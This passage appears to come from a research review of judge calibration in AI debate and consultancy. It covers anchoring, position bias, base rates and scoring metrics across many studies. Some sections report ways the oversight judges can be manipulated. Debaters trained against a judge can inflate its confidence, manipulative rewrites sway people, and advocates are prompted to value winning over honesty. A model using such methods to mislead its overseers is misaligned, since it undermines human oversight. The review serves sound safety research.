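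The two studies conflict mainly because they used different comparisons. A judge who always agrees with the advocate in the study by Rahman and colleagues is right half the time, while a person who always agrees with the model in the study by Recchia and colleagues is right 75 per cent of the time. Arguments for both answers make people rely less on whatever source they would otherwise follow. In the Recchia study, people who had read such arguments moved 1.07 in log odds toward the model's answer, compared with 1.60 for those who had not. This helps when the source is often wrong, but it can reduce accuracy when the source is usually right.

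The COVID-19 data provide a check on this explanation. Judges were right in 84 per cent of sessions when the consultant was right and in 37 per cent when it was wrong. If those rates had held with a consultant that was right three quarters of the time, judges would have been right in 72 per cent of sessions, slightly better than the 70 per cent they achieved with debate. The advantage of two advocates in this study therefore depends on how often the lone advocate had to defend a false claim.

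The studies also differed in what the arguments contained. GPT-4o's debaters could cite sources and answer each other, whereas the other study used written arguments with no replies. People then talked to a model that had its own opinion, which may have undone some of the balance.

### Arguments that bring no new information

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested arguments on commonsense questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o wrote one short case for and one against each of 200 possible answers, half of them correct. People and 17 language models then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Some raters saw the case for the answer, some saw the case against it and some saw both. The human baseline came from earlier ratings by other people who saw no arguments.

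The arguments described circumstances that would make an answer more or less plausible, but gave no evidence that those circumstances applied. A careful rater should therefore have changed their ratings very little. The table averages the results for the study's two sets of questions.

| Raters | Rating after the case for, minus rating after the case against | Right answers minus wrong ones, no arguments | Right answers minus wrong ones, both arguments |
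|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI models | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Other models | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

One-sided arguments moved the OpenAI models twice as far as they moved people. These models may have moved especially far because GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the arguments, but the other models also moved further than people did.

Showing both arguments brought the average rating back close to where it had started, especially for the models, but it also reduced the difference between the ratings of right and wrong answers by about a third for people and by half for the models from other companies. People and models both rated right answers as less plausible, and the models also rated wrong answers as more plausible. If the ratings were probabilities, this would be a loss of discrimination, and it could make a Brier score worse even if the judge no longer leaned toward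 either side. The same may have happened to the people who read both arguments in the study by Recchia and colleagues.

People who read an argument for a right answer rated that answer about a third of a point lower. Palta and colleagues suggest that an argument for something obvious makes readers wonder why it needs one. The models, by contrast, gave right answers higher ratings after an argument for them.

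The information advocates have that the judge lacks may therefore matter more than the number of advocates. In the debates about stories, the judge depended on the advocates for every fact. Khan and colleagues had copies of GPT-4 debate general-knowledge and reasoning questions before a GPT-4 judge. The judge did worse on nine of ten benchmarks than a single copy of the model using the best of several standard prompts. The debaters had no information that the judge lacked, and half of what the judge read was a case for the wrong answer.

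### Training a judge to state better probabilities

Training can reduce a model judge's overconfidence. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, needed a judge whose probabilities they could use to reward debaters. When they asked GPT-4-Turbo for probabilities, its answers were overconfident and clustered near 0 and 100 per cent. It also sided with a lone consultant 72 per cent of the time, although the consultant was right in only half the cases. The people who judged claims about COVID-19 sided with a lone consultant at almost the same rate.

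The researchers trained the model further on human verdicts from the two earlier studies of debates about stories. It became more accurate and better calibrated on transcripts kept out of the training, in both debates and consultancies. They got the best probabilities by measuring how likely the model was to name each debater as the winner, instead of asking it for a number.

With this judge, Arnesen and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the advocates:

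| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposed consultants separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Two opposed consultants together, neither having seen the other's speeches | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points gained by replacing one consultant with a debate therefore required no exchange between the advocates. Four of those seven came from averaging two separate verdicts, the same precaution that the role gap suggests for an advocate. Verdicts were also as accurate after one round of debate, when nobody could reply, as after two. For these models, the benefit came mostly from hearing a case for each answer and hardly at all from rebuttal.

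The debaters were small Llama models trained on speeches that had raised the judge's confidence in the assigned answer. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 points during this training. By the end, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as at the start. Consultants trained the same way quoted 70 per cent fewer, and by the end 98 per cent of the quotations in their second speech repeated quotations from the first. A judge who counted each repetition as new evidence would become overconfident.

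Good calibration at the start of such training may not last. Arnesen and colleagues tested the judge's calibration on speeches by people and GPT-4 models, but the new advocates were learning to raise this particular judge's confidence. A debater can get more reward by moving the judge's probability from 0.7 to 0.9 on an answer that already wins, which leaves accuracy unchanged but may harm calibration. The judge also sided with an early version of the Llama consultant only 36 per cent of the time. That version had learned from existing debate transcripts but not yet from the judge's verdicts, and the researchers suspect that its speeches were either weaker than those the judge had trained on or unfamiliar. A developer who trains debaters against a judge should therefore check the judge's calibration again on the new speeches.

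### Model judges with human belief profiles

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the debates about COVID-19. Without a persona, it was right 69.8 per cent of the time, about as often as the human judges. Its accuracy was 78.5 per cent when the prompt gave it the background and beliefs of one of the human participants and the debaters knew this profile. Its accuracy was 77.3 per cent when the debaters did not know the profile, so most of the gain did not depend on debaters adapting to the judge.

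These results don't show whether the persona improved calibration. The study's Brier scores and calibration curves are for its human judges, and the model judges in consultancies were prompted to give a verdict of true or false, without a probability. The consultancy prompt with a persona also contains more detailed rules on what counts as verified evidence than the one without. If the debate prompts differed in the same way, the belief profile may not be the only cause of the higher accuracy.

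### How confidently a judge believes a falsehood

A judge that is wrong but unsure does less harm than one that is wrong and certain. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, propose a measure that takes this into account. In their experiment, one model explained the correct answer to a question about a common misconception, another argued for a false answer, and a third copy of the same model picked one. If cᵢ is the judge's confidence on question i, the measure is

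confidence-weighted override rate = (sum of cᵢ over the questions where the judge chose the falsehood) / (sum of cᵢ over all questions)

The judge rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers divided this rating by 5 and multiplied the result by the larger of the probabilities that the model assigned to the two answers. For example, a rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give a confidence of 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

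Despite its name, the measure doesn't detect general overconfidence, because multiplying every cᵢ by the same number doesn't change the result. Three invented judges, each wrong on three questions out of ten, illustrate this. The Brier score treats their confidence as a probability.

| Judge's confidence | Confidence-weighted rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every question | 0.30 | 0.25 |
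| 0.6 on every question | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 when right, 0.5 when wrong | 0.19 | 0.08 |

The rate is lower than the share of wrong verdicts only if the judge is less confident when it is wrong. It therefore measures how well the judge's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, weighted by how often the judge is deceived.

Agarwal and Khanna tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. The judges' stated confidence was usually lower when they chose the falsehood, but Phi-4, one of the two largest, stayed fairly confident in its mistakes. The model with the correct answer had to explain it neutrally while its opponent was told to be forceful and emotional, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of rhetoric than about two equal advocates.

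### Taking a stance when asked to judge

Judging may itself make a model more decisive. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions on which people disagree, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. They asked five models to answer the questions, to judge arguments for the two sides, and to decide debates about them. The models could declare a tie or stay neutral in every role, but they did so far less often when judging arguments or deciding debates than when answering directly, where they often did.

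The judges' prompt asked them to compare two texts for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, so their preferences don't necessarily show that the judge's role made them overconfident about the question itself. A judge can consistently prefer the better essay on social circles while thinking that the question has no answer. Radharapu and colleagues found that their judges did attend to the quality of the reasoning and presentation. When they replaced the arguments with a bare yes and a bare no, the judges became extremely neutral.

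When a system needs probabilities, the danger is that a developer will treat a judge's verdict on which argument is better as an estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. The judge should be asked about these separately, since it may be confident about one and unsure about the other. The researchers also report that debate judges tended to keep their initial stance whichever models were debating. On questions without a right answer, we can't tell from this whether the judges were too stubborn or the arguments too weak.

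### Judges tested in 2026

Carro and colleagues tested people and more recent models on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides.

Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after a consultancy. After a debate, very confident verdicts were more reliable than less confident ones, and people who had started with low confidence gained the most. The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than these figures suggest. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which would give the final 9-point difference a standard error of about 8 points. The debate group also started 10 points lower,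 so it had more room to improve.

In the simplest version of the test, the models were not given a false belief and already knew most of the answers. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after it read the debates (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent (p = 0.068). If Claude had assigned a 90 per cent probability to its chosen answer both times, its Brier score would have worsened from 0.13 to 0.18. If a debate makes a judge less accurate, the judge must also become less confident to stay calibrated.

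Elasky and colleagues tested other recent judges on programming and logic problems, with debaters that chose their own positions. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong solution. In the other two, it had no effect, and the judges checked the solution less often when a critic was present. This study, too, measured how often judges classified solutions correctly, not how well their probabilities matched the truth.

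The clearest calibration results for model judges under assigned advocacy still come from GPT-4-Turbo in 2024. Current models may be better calibrated, but higher accuracy alone doesn't prove it. Researchers could test this with little more work than their current experiments take, by asking the models for a probability before and after each debate, and again after each side's case alone.

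## Anchoring: opening speeches, first numbers and earlier scores

A judge who hears an advocate call a claim "90 per cent certain" may settle on a higher probability than a judge who hears the same evidence without the number. *Anchoring* occurs when an earlier number or claim pulls the final estimate toward it by more than its worth as evidence justifies. In the classic demonstration by Tversky and Kahneman (1974), people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 per cent after a 10 and 45 per cent after a 65.

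### When a pull is larger than its worth

The *anchoring index* expresses the shift in the estimate as a share of the distance between the anchors:

anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the anchoring index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10) = 0.36. An index of 0 means that people ignored the anchor, and 1 means that their estimates moved as far as the anchor did. The wheel's number carried no information about Africa, so the right index was 0 and all of the 0.36 is bias.

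An advocate's figure may carry information, since a prosecutor who demands twelve years may know how courts have punished similar crimes. Suppose a judge estimates 80 months from the file, with a typical error of 20 months, and an independent expert names a figure with a typical error of 40. The best estimate gives the expert's figure a weight of 20²/(20² + 40²) = 0.20, so a judge with an anchoring index of 0.28 moves too far toward it. If the expert's typical error is 30 months, the right weight is 0.31, and the same judge moves slightly too little. A prosecutor who always asks for 30 months too many can be as informative as the expert, provided the judge knows this and subtracts the 30.

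In most experiments the researchers choose the demand, so it contains no information about the case, but the participants don't know that. How far their judgments move toward the demand shows how much weight they give such demands, but not whether that weight is excessive. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) reviews two findings that suggest it is. In criminal cases, participants moved toward a prosecutor's demand even when they knew it was random. In a civil case, a larger claim by the plaintiff raised the damages without changing how severe people thought the harm was, even though severity is what they might have inferred from the claim.

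Psychologists disagree about what an anchor changes. On one account, people first consider whether the anchor could be right, which brings supporting evidence to mind. On another, the anchor leaves their beliefs unchanged and shifts only how they translate them into numbers. If the second account is right, a judge who states probabilities may still rank claims correctly by how likely they are, and the anchor would damage only calibration.

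### Prosecutors' demands and the last word

Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 studies of legal decisions with 8,549 participants. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies that had a control group without an anchor and 0.91 in the others. The larger figure may combine upward and downward pulls, because studies without a control group can only compare one anchor with another. The 0.91 effect is slightly larger than the biggest gap between forensic experts who thought they worked for opposite sides (0.85). The researchers also found signs of publication bias, so the true effects may be smaller.

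*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects from all fields, found a large average effect (0.825 standard deviations), but a smaller effect or none for numbers that people merely happened to see. Many courtroom experiments made participants consider the anchor by asking whether the prosecutor's demand was too high or too low, a question no real judge has to answer. In one study from 2005, the effect disappeared when participants were not asked this question.

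In many courts the defence speaks last. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2005), in *The Last Word in Court*, found that this order, which should help the defendant, also has a disadvantage. The defence's recommendation moved toward the demand the prosecution had just made. The defence therefore failed to balance that demand and passed part of the demand's influence on to the judge.

Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, tested whether speaking first is an advantage. They gave 475 German law students the file of a manslaughter case, in which a man had found his partner kissing another man in a bar and hit him with a bottle. The students read each side's demand, in one order or the other, and then set the sentence without being asked to assess the demands first. All figures in the table are in months.

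| Prosecution demands | Defence demands | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

When the prosecution spoke first and raised its demand from 105 to 153 months, the sentence rose from 89.5 to 102.9 months, giving an anchoring index of 13.4/48 = 0.28. The index for the defence's demand was (102.9 − 84.7)/48 = 0.38. When the defence spoke first, the two indices were 0.31 and 0.35. Each advocate therefore moved the sentence by about a third of any change in their demand, and speaking order made no detectable difference.

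This does not contradict the 2005 result, because Imhoff and Nickolaus fixed the defence's demand in advance. If real defence lawyers raised their demand by 30 per cent of any increase in the prosecution's, a prosecutor who asked for 48 more months would add about 19 months to the sentence instead of 13. Imhoff and Nickolaus doubt that experienced lawyers with a prepared case adjust their demands like this.

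They also accept that their students may have been sensible to use the demands, since both came from legal experts. There was no correct sentence to compare against, so nobody can say whether an index of 0.28 was too high. The demands still influenced the students without the leading question, which fits the idea that the students treated the demands as information.

A defendant's sentence depended more on who was judging when the prosecution and defence demands were further apart, even though their midpoint was the same. When the demands were 30 months apart, the sentences had a standard deviation of 14 or 21 months, depending on the order of the demands. When they were 126 months apart, it was 31 or 28 months. Imhoff and Nickolaus conclude that some students followed the prosecution and others the defence, but the same spread would appear if every student blended the two demands and the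 proportions varied from student to student.

Evidence may affect judges differently from numbers. Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli (1972), in *Order of Presentation at Trial*, found that the side presenting its evidence second had an advantage. Other studies have found an advantage for the side that goes first, and psychologists have long disagreed about when to expect each effect. A system that runs every debate once, in a fixed order, therefore risks a bias in a direction its developer can't predict.

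### Model judges that see an earlier score

When a model grades a revised text, the prompt often contains the previous version's score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the new score in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts contained only the text and the criteria, some also described the text as a revision, and some further added an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew the earlier score at random from below the acceptance threshold of 4, but presented it as genuine.

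Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when they saw an earlier score. Grades fell by an average of 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. The share of texts that Claude accepted fell by 22 percentage points. All of these models are now at least a generation old.

The size of the earlier score sometimes made no difference. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 without any history, 4.80 when it knew the text was a revision and 4.36 when it also saw an earlier score. The result was almost the same whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The anchoring index for this text is therefore close to zero, even though the average fell by more than half a point from the condition without history. Detecting this *threshold pattern* requires a control condition without an anchor. The pattern appeared most clearly in GPT-4.1,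 partly in Llama 3.2 3B and not in two larger Llama models.

The judge couldn't know that the earlier scores were random, so it could reasonably have treated a low one as evidence. But in that case it should have given lower scores after seeing a 1.0 than after seeing a 3.9. The prompts with scores also included the attempt number, so the experiment can't show that the score alone caused the fall.

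Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies with GPT-4.1 on a different text, a summary. One was an instruction to analyse each criterion before scoring, and the other was an instruction to disregard earlier scores and revisions.

| Added instruction | Average without earlier score | Average with earlier score | Fall | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
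| Analyse each criterion first | 4.46 | 3.83 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Disregard earlier scores | 4.50 | 4.04 | 0.46 | −0.01 |

The warning stopped the size of the earlier score from affecting the model's grade, but the presence of a score still lowered the grade by almost half a point. Step-by-step analysis made both effects larger.

The warning worked better on a task with known answers, where GPT-4.1 sorted business messages by whether they complied with the rules. On 219 messages, a wrong earlier label in the prompt lowered accuracy from 76 to 68 per cent when there was no warning. With the warning, accuracy was 74 per cent whether or not the prompt contained the wrong label. The model gave labels without probabilities, so the experiment does not measure calibration.

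Tapwal, Kumar and Maple had more success in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) by changing the order of the judge's work. Five small models compared pairs of equivalent summaries with misleading labels about who had written them, and were then given the "true" labels. They changed their verdict in 76 to 85 per cent of cases. When they first had to write notes with quotations, which they could not alter afterwards, they changed their verdict in 5 to 22 per cent. Part of the improvement may come from ties, which became much more common with this method. The study gives no margins of error.

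An anchor can also shift a model's underlying probabilities in ways its final answer doesn't show. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) repeated the wheel experiment with similar questions on six small models, the newest from early 2024. It measured the probability each model gave to every answer from 0 to 100 per cent, rather than collecting one answer, and used these probabilities to calculate the model's average answer. Raising the anchor from 10 to 65 typically raised this average by 7.17 points, an index of 0.13. The human index of 0.36 comes from a single question, so the comparison doesn't show that models are more resistant than people.

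### Position bias in older and newer models

A model judge can favour an answer because it comes first or second in the prompt. This *position bias* was severe in some 2024 models. For example, Khan and colleagues found that their GPT-4-Turbo judge often reversed its verdict when they swapped the answers' labels.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports the same tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each judge chose the better of two answers to a question, and the researchers then swapped the order of the answers and asked again. They counted the verdicts that changed and subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same prompt twice. If 12 of 100 verdicts change after a swap and 4 change after a repeat, the excess is 8 per 100.

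The excess was 37 and 21 per 100 for the two older judges and at most 6 for any of the newer ones. Other biases have not faded this way. The 2026 judges reacted to an emotional tone, and to citations added to an answer, at least as strongly as the 2024 judges did. But the citations were invented, so it may be reasonable to distrust them.

These figures count reversed verdicts, and the language models in the study stated no probabilities. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. Under four of the cues, including position, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24 per cent of prompts while its verdict stayed the same, which was about as common as a changed verdict. A 2026 language model might have similar shifts that its verdicts don't show.

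All eight typed decision models had a position bias, with an excess of up to 24 per 100, even though developers offer some of them as sources of calibrated probabilities. The better-calibrated models were not less biased. Presenting each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes the position bias by construction. The equivalent for a debate is to run it twice, swapping who speaks first. The study tested only pairs of finished answers, so it doesn't show whether speaking order affects current models' judgments in a long exchange.

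### Debates rewritten to sway the judge

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested people on debates in which one side used a manipulative style. Two model debaters argued about who was guilty in a short detective story, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each gave an opening account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways: adding logical fallacies, adding jargon, making them longer or repeatedly returning to a point from that side's opening. They left the other side's speeches unchanged.

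Liu and colleagues call the last of these anchoring. It involves no number, and the opening speeches were the same in every version of a story. The experiment therefore tests whether it helps to hold the judge to an early claim, but not whether a claim has more influence because it comes early.

The 369 participants each read one of 68 debates, without seeing the story, and chose a culprit.

| Rewritten side | Chose the first speaker's suspect |
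|---|---|
| Neither | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 49.7% |

The main result, a shift of 8.6 percentage points toward the manipulated side (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), is half the difference between the last two rows. This is an average, and the effect may differ between the two speakers. Compared with the untouched debates, rewriting the second speaker's case raised support for that speaker by 21 points, while rewriting the first speaker's case lowered support for the first speaker by 4. Only 72 people read an untouched debate, and the difference between the two effects is about two standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

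For anchoring alone, the shift was 9.2 points (interval −2.4 to 20.4, p = 0.105). None of the four styles had a significant effect by itself, and the study had too few people per style to tell them apart. Greater length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but the longer speeches also contained an extra reason with supporting facts, so readers who gave that side more credit may have been responding to the evidence rather than the length.

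The researchers had also screened the rewritten debates with six models, and kept a version only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The result shows that manipulations that work on a model can also work on people, but without this screening the effect would probably be smaller than 8.6 points.

Participants were right 63 per cent of the time when the side with the right answer spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. But the right side always spoke first in two of the four stories and always second in the other two, so the first pair may have been easier. Among participants who explained their choice, accuracy ranged from 29 to 72 per cent across the four stories.

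Confidence did not predict accuracy. The 107 people who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, while participants overall were right about 52 per cent of the time. If a high rating meant a probability of 0.9, being right half the time would give a Brier score of 0.41, far worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. The manipulation may not have caused this overconfidence, since these people had only six short speeches to help them choose between two plausible suspects.

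Recognising the manipulation may help people resist it. People who correctly named the manipulated side chose it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. But they named the side after giving their verdict, and someone who has just rejected a speaker may be more willing to call that speaker biased.

### Numbers from assigned advocates

None of these studies gave a model judge a probability stated by an advocate with an assigned side. Much of the evidence concerns anchors that no advocate set, such as a wheel of fortune, an earlier score or the position of an answer. The courtroom experiments come closer, because opposing sides made the demands, but the judges were people and there was no correct sentence to compare their decisions with. In the detective debates, the advocates had assigned sides and the answers were known, but the judges were again people and the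 anchors were claims rather than probabilities.

If a coin toss chose the advocate's side and the instructions told it to sound certain, its "95 per cent" adds no evidence beyond its arguments. The judge's prompt can explain this, but the number might still influence the judge. The people at the wheel could also see that their number was random, and it still affected their estimates.

A direct test would use otherwise identical speeches about claims with known answers, randomly assigned to include "60 per cent", "95 per cent" or no number. Comparing the first two versions would give the anchoring index, and the third would show any threshold pattern like GPT-4.1's. With an index of 0.3, the judge's probabilities would differ by 0.105 between the first two versions. This would add at least 0.0028 to the mean Brier score, by the same arithmetic as for the role gap.

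Two opposed numbers could do more damage than one. Suppose a judge would otherwise give a claim a well-founded probability of 0.90, but one advocate says 0.95, the other says 0.05, and the judge gives each of their numbers a weight of 0.3. The verdict becomes 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.66, which adds 0.058 to the expected score. The advocates' numbers would pull every verdict toward the middle and make a good judge underconfident. Nobody has shown that judges combine probabilities in this way. Imhoff and Nickolaus concluded that individual students choosing prison terms followed one demand or the other, and that only the group's average reflected both. If judges treated probabilities the same way, their verdicts would scatter instead of moving toward the middle. A developer can avoid either problem by deleting the advocates' probabilities from the transcript before the judge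 reads it.

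## Base rates when sides are assigned by coin toss

Before hearing any argument, a judge should start from the base rate, meaning how often claims of this kind are true. Assigned advocacy can interfere with this in two ways. A judge may know the base rate but ignore it once the arguments begin, which psychologists call *base-rate neglect*. Or a developer may take a judge that handles an experiment's base rate correctly and use it where the base rate is different. The second problem is easy to overlook because most experiments with a lone advocate assign it the right answer to defend exactly half the time.

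### From a coin toss to other base rates

Suppose a coin toss decides whether an advocate defends the right answer or a wrong one. After hearing the argument, a well-calibrated judge gives the advocate's answer a probability of 0.70. The odds were 1 before the argument and are now 0.70/0.30 = 2.33, so the argument has a likelihood ratio of 2.33.

If the same argument comes from an advocate who is right 92.5 per cent of the time, a figure from the climate-change run of the study by Rahman and colleagues, the prior odds are 0.925/0.075 = 12.33. The new odds are 12.33 × 2.33 = 28.8, and the correct probability is 0.97. If the advocate is right only 10 per cent of the time, the new odds are 0.111 × 2.33 = 0.26, and the correct probability is 0.21.

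| Judge's probability under a coin toss | Advocate right 10% of the time | Right 75% | Right 92.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

A judge who keeps saying 0.70 adds 0.07 to the expected Brier score when the advocate is right 92.5 per cent of the time, and 0.24 when it is right 10 per cent of the time. Neither error would be visible in the judge's calibration plot from the coin-toss experiment. An advocate could plausibly be wrong nearly all the time. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the judges Elasky and colleagues used, solved 12.5 per cent of their logic puzzles when it worked alone, so it would usually be wrong if it advocated its own solutions.

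To make the correction, the judge adds 2.51 to its log odds for the first advocate and subtracts 2.20 for the second. This assumes that the argument is equally good evidence in both settings. But an advocate that picks its own answer is wrong mainly on questions that mislead it, and its arguments for those wrong answers may be unusually convincing.

Assigning sides by coin toss also doesn't change the share of claims that are true. Suppose 20 per cent of the claims in a set are true, and a coin toss decides whether the advocate argues for or against each one. Advocates are then right half the time overall (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8). But a judge who sees an advocate argue *for* a claim should still start with a 0.20 probability that it is true, because the toss doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. Starting at 0.50 because advocates are right half the time adds 0.09 to the expected Brier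 score before anyone has argued. In a debate between two answers, exactly one of which is correct, 0.50 is the right starting point only if the judge has no reason to prefer either answer.

### Advocates who defend the answer they would have given

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared assigned sides with self-chosen ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued about two-choice questions from nine sources, including reading comprehension, mathematics and logic. Four models, three of them weaker, judged the arguments. With assigned sides, judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, in which a single model argues for one answer. Each consultant argued once for the right answer and once for the wrong one, and the researchers concede that being wrong half the time probably makes consultancy a weak baseline.

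The self-chosen version used no new arguments. It reused the assigned transcripts in which the consultant defended the answer that Gemini gave when asked directly. The debate version did the same, calling the debater with Gemini's preferred answer the protagonist. This method changes the base rate while keeping the text the same, but it doesn't show how an advocate behaves when it really has a choice. Gemini wrote every consultant's speech under a prompt that put winning above "absolute honesty". The judges also couldn't know that the consultant believed its answer, so they couldn't have given it extra credit for that.

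In the selected consultancies, judges were about as convinced by the consultant's wrong answers as by its right ones. In the selected debates, they agreed with the protagonist less often overall but noticed its mistakes much more often. Debate no longer had an advantage in overall accuracy. Consultancy was more accurate when the judge could not see the source text, and the two were roughly equal on the other questions.

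In the COVID-19 study, too, the advantage of debate depended on how often the lone advocate was wrong. In the invented example below, the judge accepts a consultant's answer 90 per cent of the time, whether it is right or wrong. In a debate, the judge accepts the protagonist's answer 80 per cent of the time when it is right and 50 per cent when it is wrong.

| Advocate's answer is right | Judge's accuracy, consultancy | Judge's accuracy, debate |
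|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% | 65% |
| 80% of the time | 74% | 74% |
| 95% of the time | 86% | 79% |

The judge behaves identically in every row, but debate's 15-point advantage in the first row becomes a 7-point disadvantage in the last.

Equally accurate verdicts can also differ in how informative they are. In the middle row, the consultant is right 80 per cent of the time whether the judge accepts or rejects its answer. The consultancy verdict therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a developer who wants a probability could ignore it and use the consultant's track record. In the debates, accepted answers are right 86 per cent of the time and rejected ones 62 per cent, which makes debate the better source of probabilities in this row even though its accuracy is the same. Kenton and colleagues collected answers without probabilities, so their study cannot show whether real judges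 would report such differences.

The position of the correct answer can have its own base rate. Kenton and colleagues learned that when Khan and colleagues showed each debate in only one order, they always listed the correct answer first. A judge that tended to prefer the first answer would look accurate in such a test. Kenton and colleagues randomised the order.

### A score that assumes a base rate

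When a model defends its own solution, the base rate depends on how good the model is. In the programming tests of Elasky and colleagues, the larger Qwen model solved 73.7 per cent of the problems. Its critic was free to agree or disagree, so the side it chose was informative. If a critic agreed with 90 per cent of right solutions and 40 per cent of wrong ones, for example, its disagreement would lower the probability that a solution was right from 0.74 to 0.32, and its agreement would raise it to 0.86. If the critic had been told to disagree, the probability would stay at 0.74 until the critic gave a reason.

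The judges seem to have relied heavily on the critic. In the three model pairings where debate helped, the judges classified solutions about as well as the critic did. The critic's opening speech accounted for the whole gain, and later rebuttals changed almost nothing.

Measuring that gain led to a dispute. Accuracy can flatter a judge that agrees with everything, and the researchers gave the example of a consultant who is right 60.8 per cent of the time and a judge that always agrees. The judge's accuracy is 60.8 per cent, although its verdicts contain no information. They preferred *macro-F1*, which averages a score for the verdict "right" and a score for the verdict "wrong":

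F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For every 1,000 solutions, the agreeable judge has 608 hits and 392 false alarms on "right", which gives an F1 of 0.756. It has no hits on "wrong", so its F1 there is 0. Its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.378.

A critic of this choice objected that macro-F1 favours judges who give balanced verdicts, even when they are no more accurate. If half the solutions in a set are right, two judges who guess at random will both have an accuracy of 50 per cent. But a judge who says "right" half the time will have a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who says "right" 90 per cent of the time will have a macro-F1 of 0.40. Since consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree with the consultant, macro-F1 could make debate look better than it is.

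The researchers replied by calculating the scores that random guessing would produce. On the programming problems, the Qwen judge accepted 79.0 per cent of solutions after a debate and 86.4 per cent after a consultancy. Random guessing at those rates would give macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487 respectively, a difference of about 1 point, whereas the actual difference was 14 points. The objection is right in principle, but the different acceptance rates explain little of this gap.

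It is hard to say which score is fair, because each assumes a different base rate. Ordinary accuracy uses the test's own rate, with 73.7 per cent of solutions right, and by that measure debate gained 7.6 points. *Balanced accuracy* averages the judge's success on right solutions and its success on wrong ones, as if half the solutions were right. By that measure debate gained 14.3 points. A developer whose model is usually right would see the smaller gain. The two gains imply that the judge rejected about 28 percentage points more of the wrong solutions and accepted right ones about as often as before. Elasky and colleagues report a drop of 7 to 10 points in wrongly accepted solutions, which fits these figures only if it is measured as a share of all solutions.

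### The prosecutor's and the defence attorney's fallacies

Advocates can also encourage a judge to neglect a base rate. Thompson and Schumann described two ways of doing so in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (1987). Suppose a burglar left blood of a type that 1 per cent of people have, and the suspect has it too. About 10,000 people could have committed the burglary.

The *prosecutor's fallacy* is to argue that because an innocent person has only a 1 per cent chance of matching, the suspect is 99 per cent likely to be guilty. This confuses the probability of a match given innocence with the probability of innocence given a match. The *defence attorney's fallacy* is to argue that because about 100 innocent people would also match, the suspect is one of 101 candidates and the match is practically worthless.

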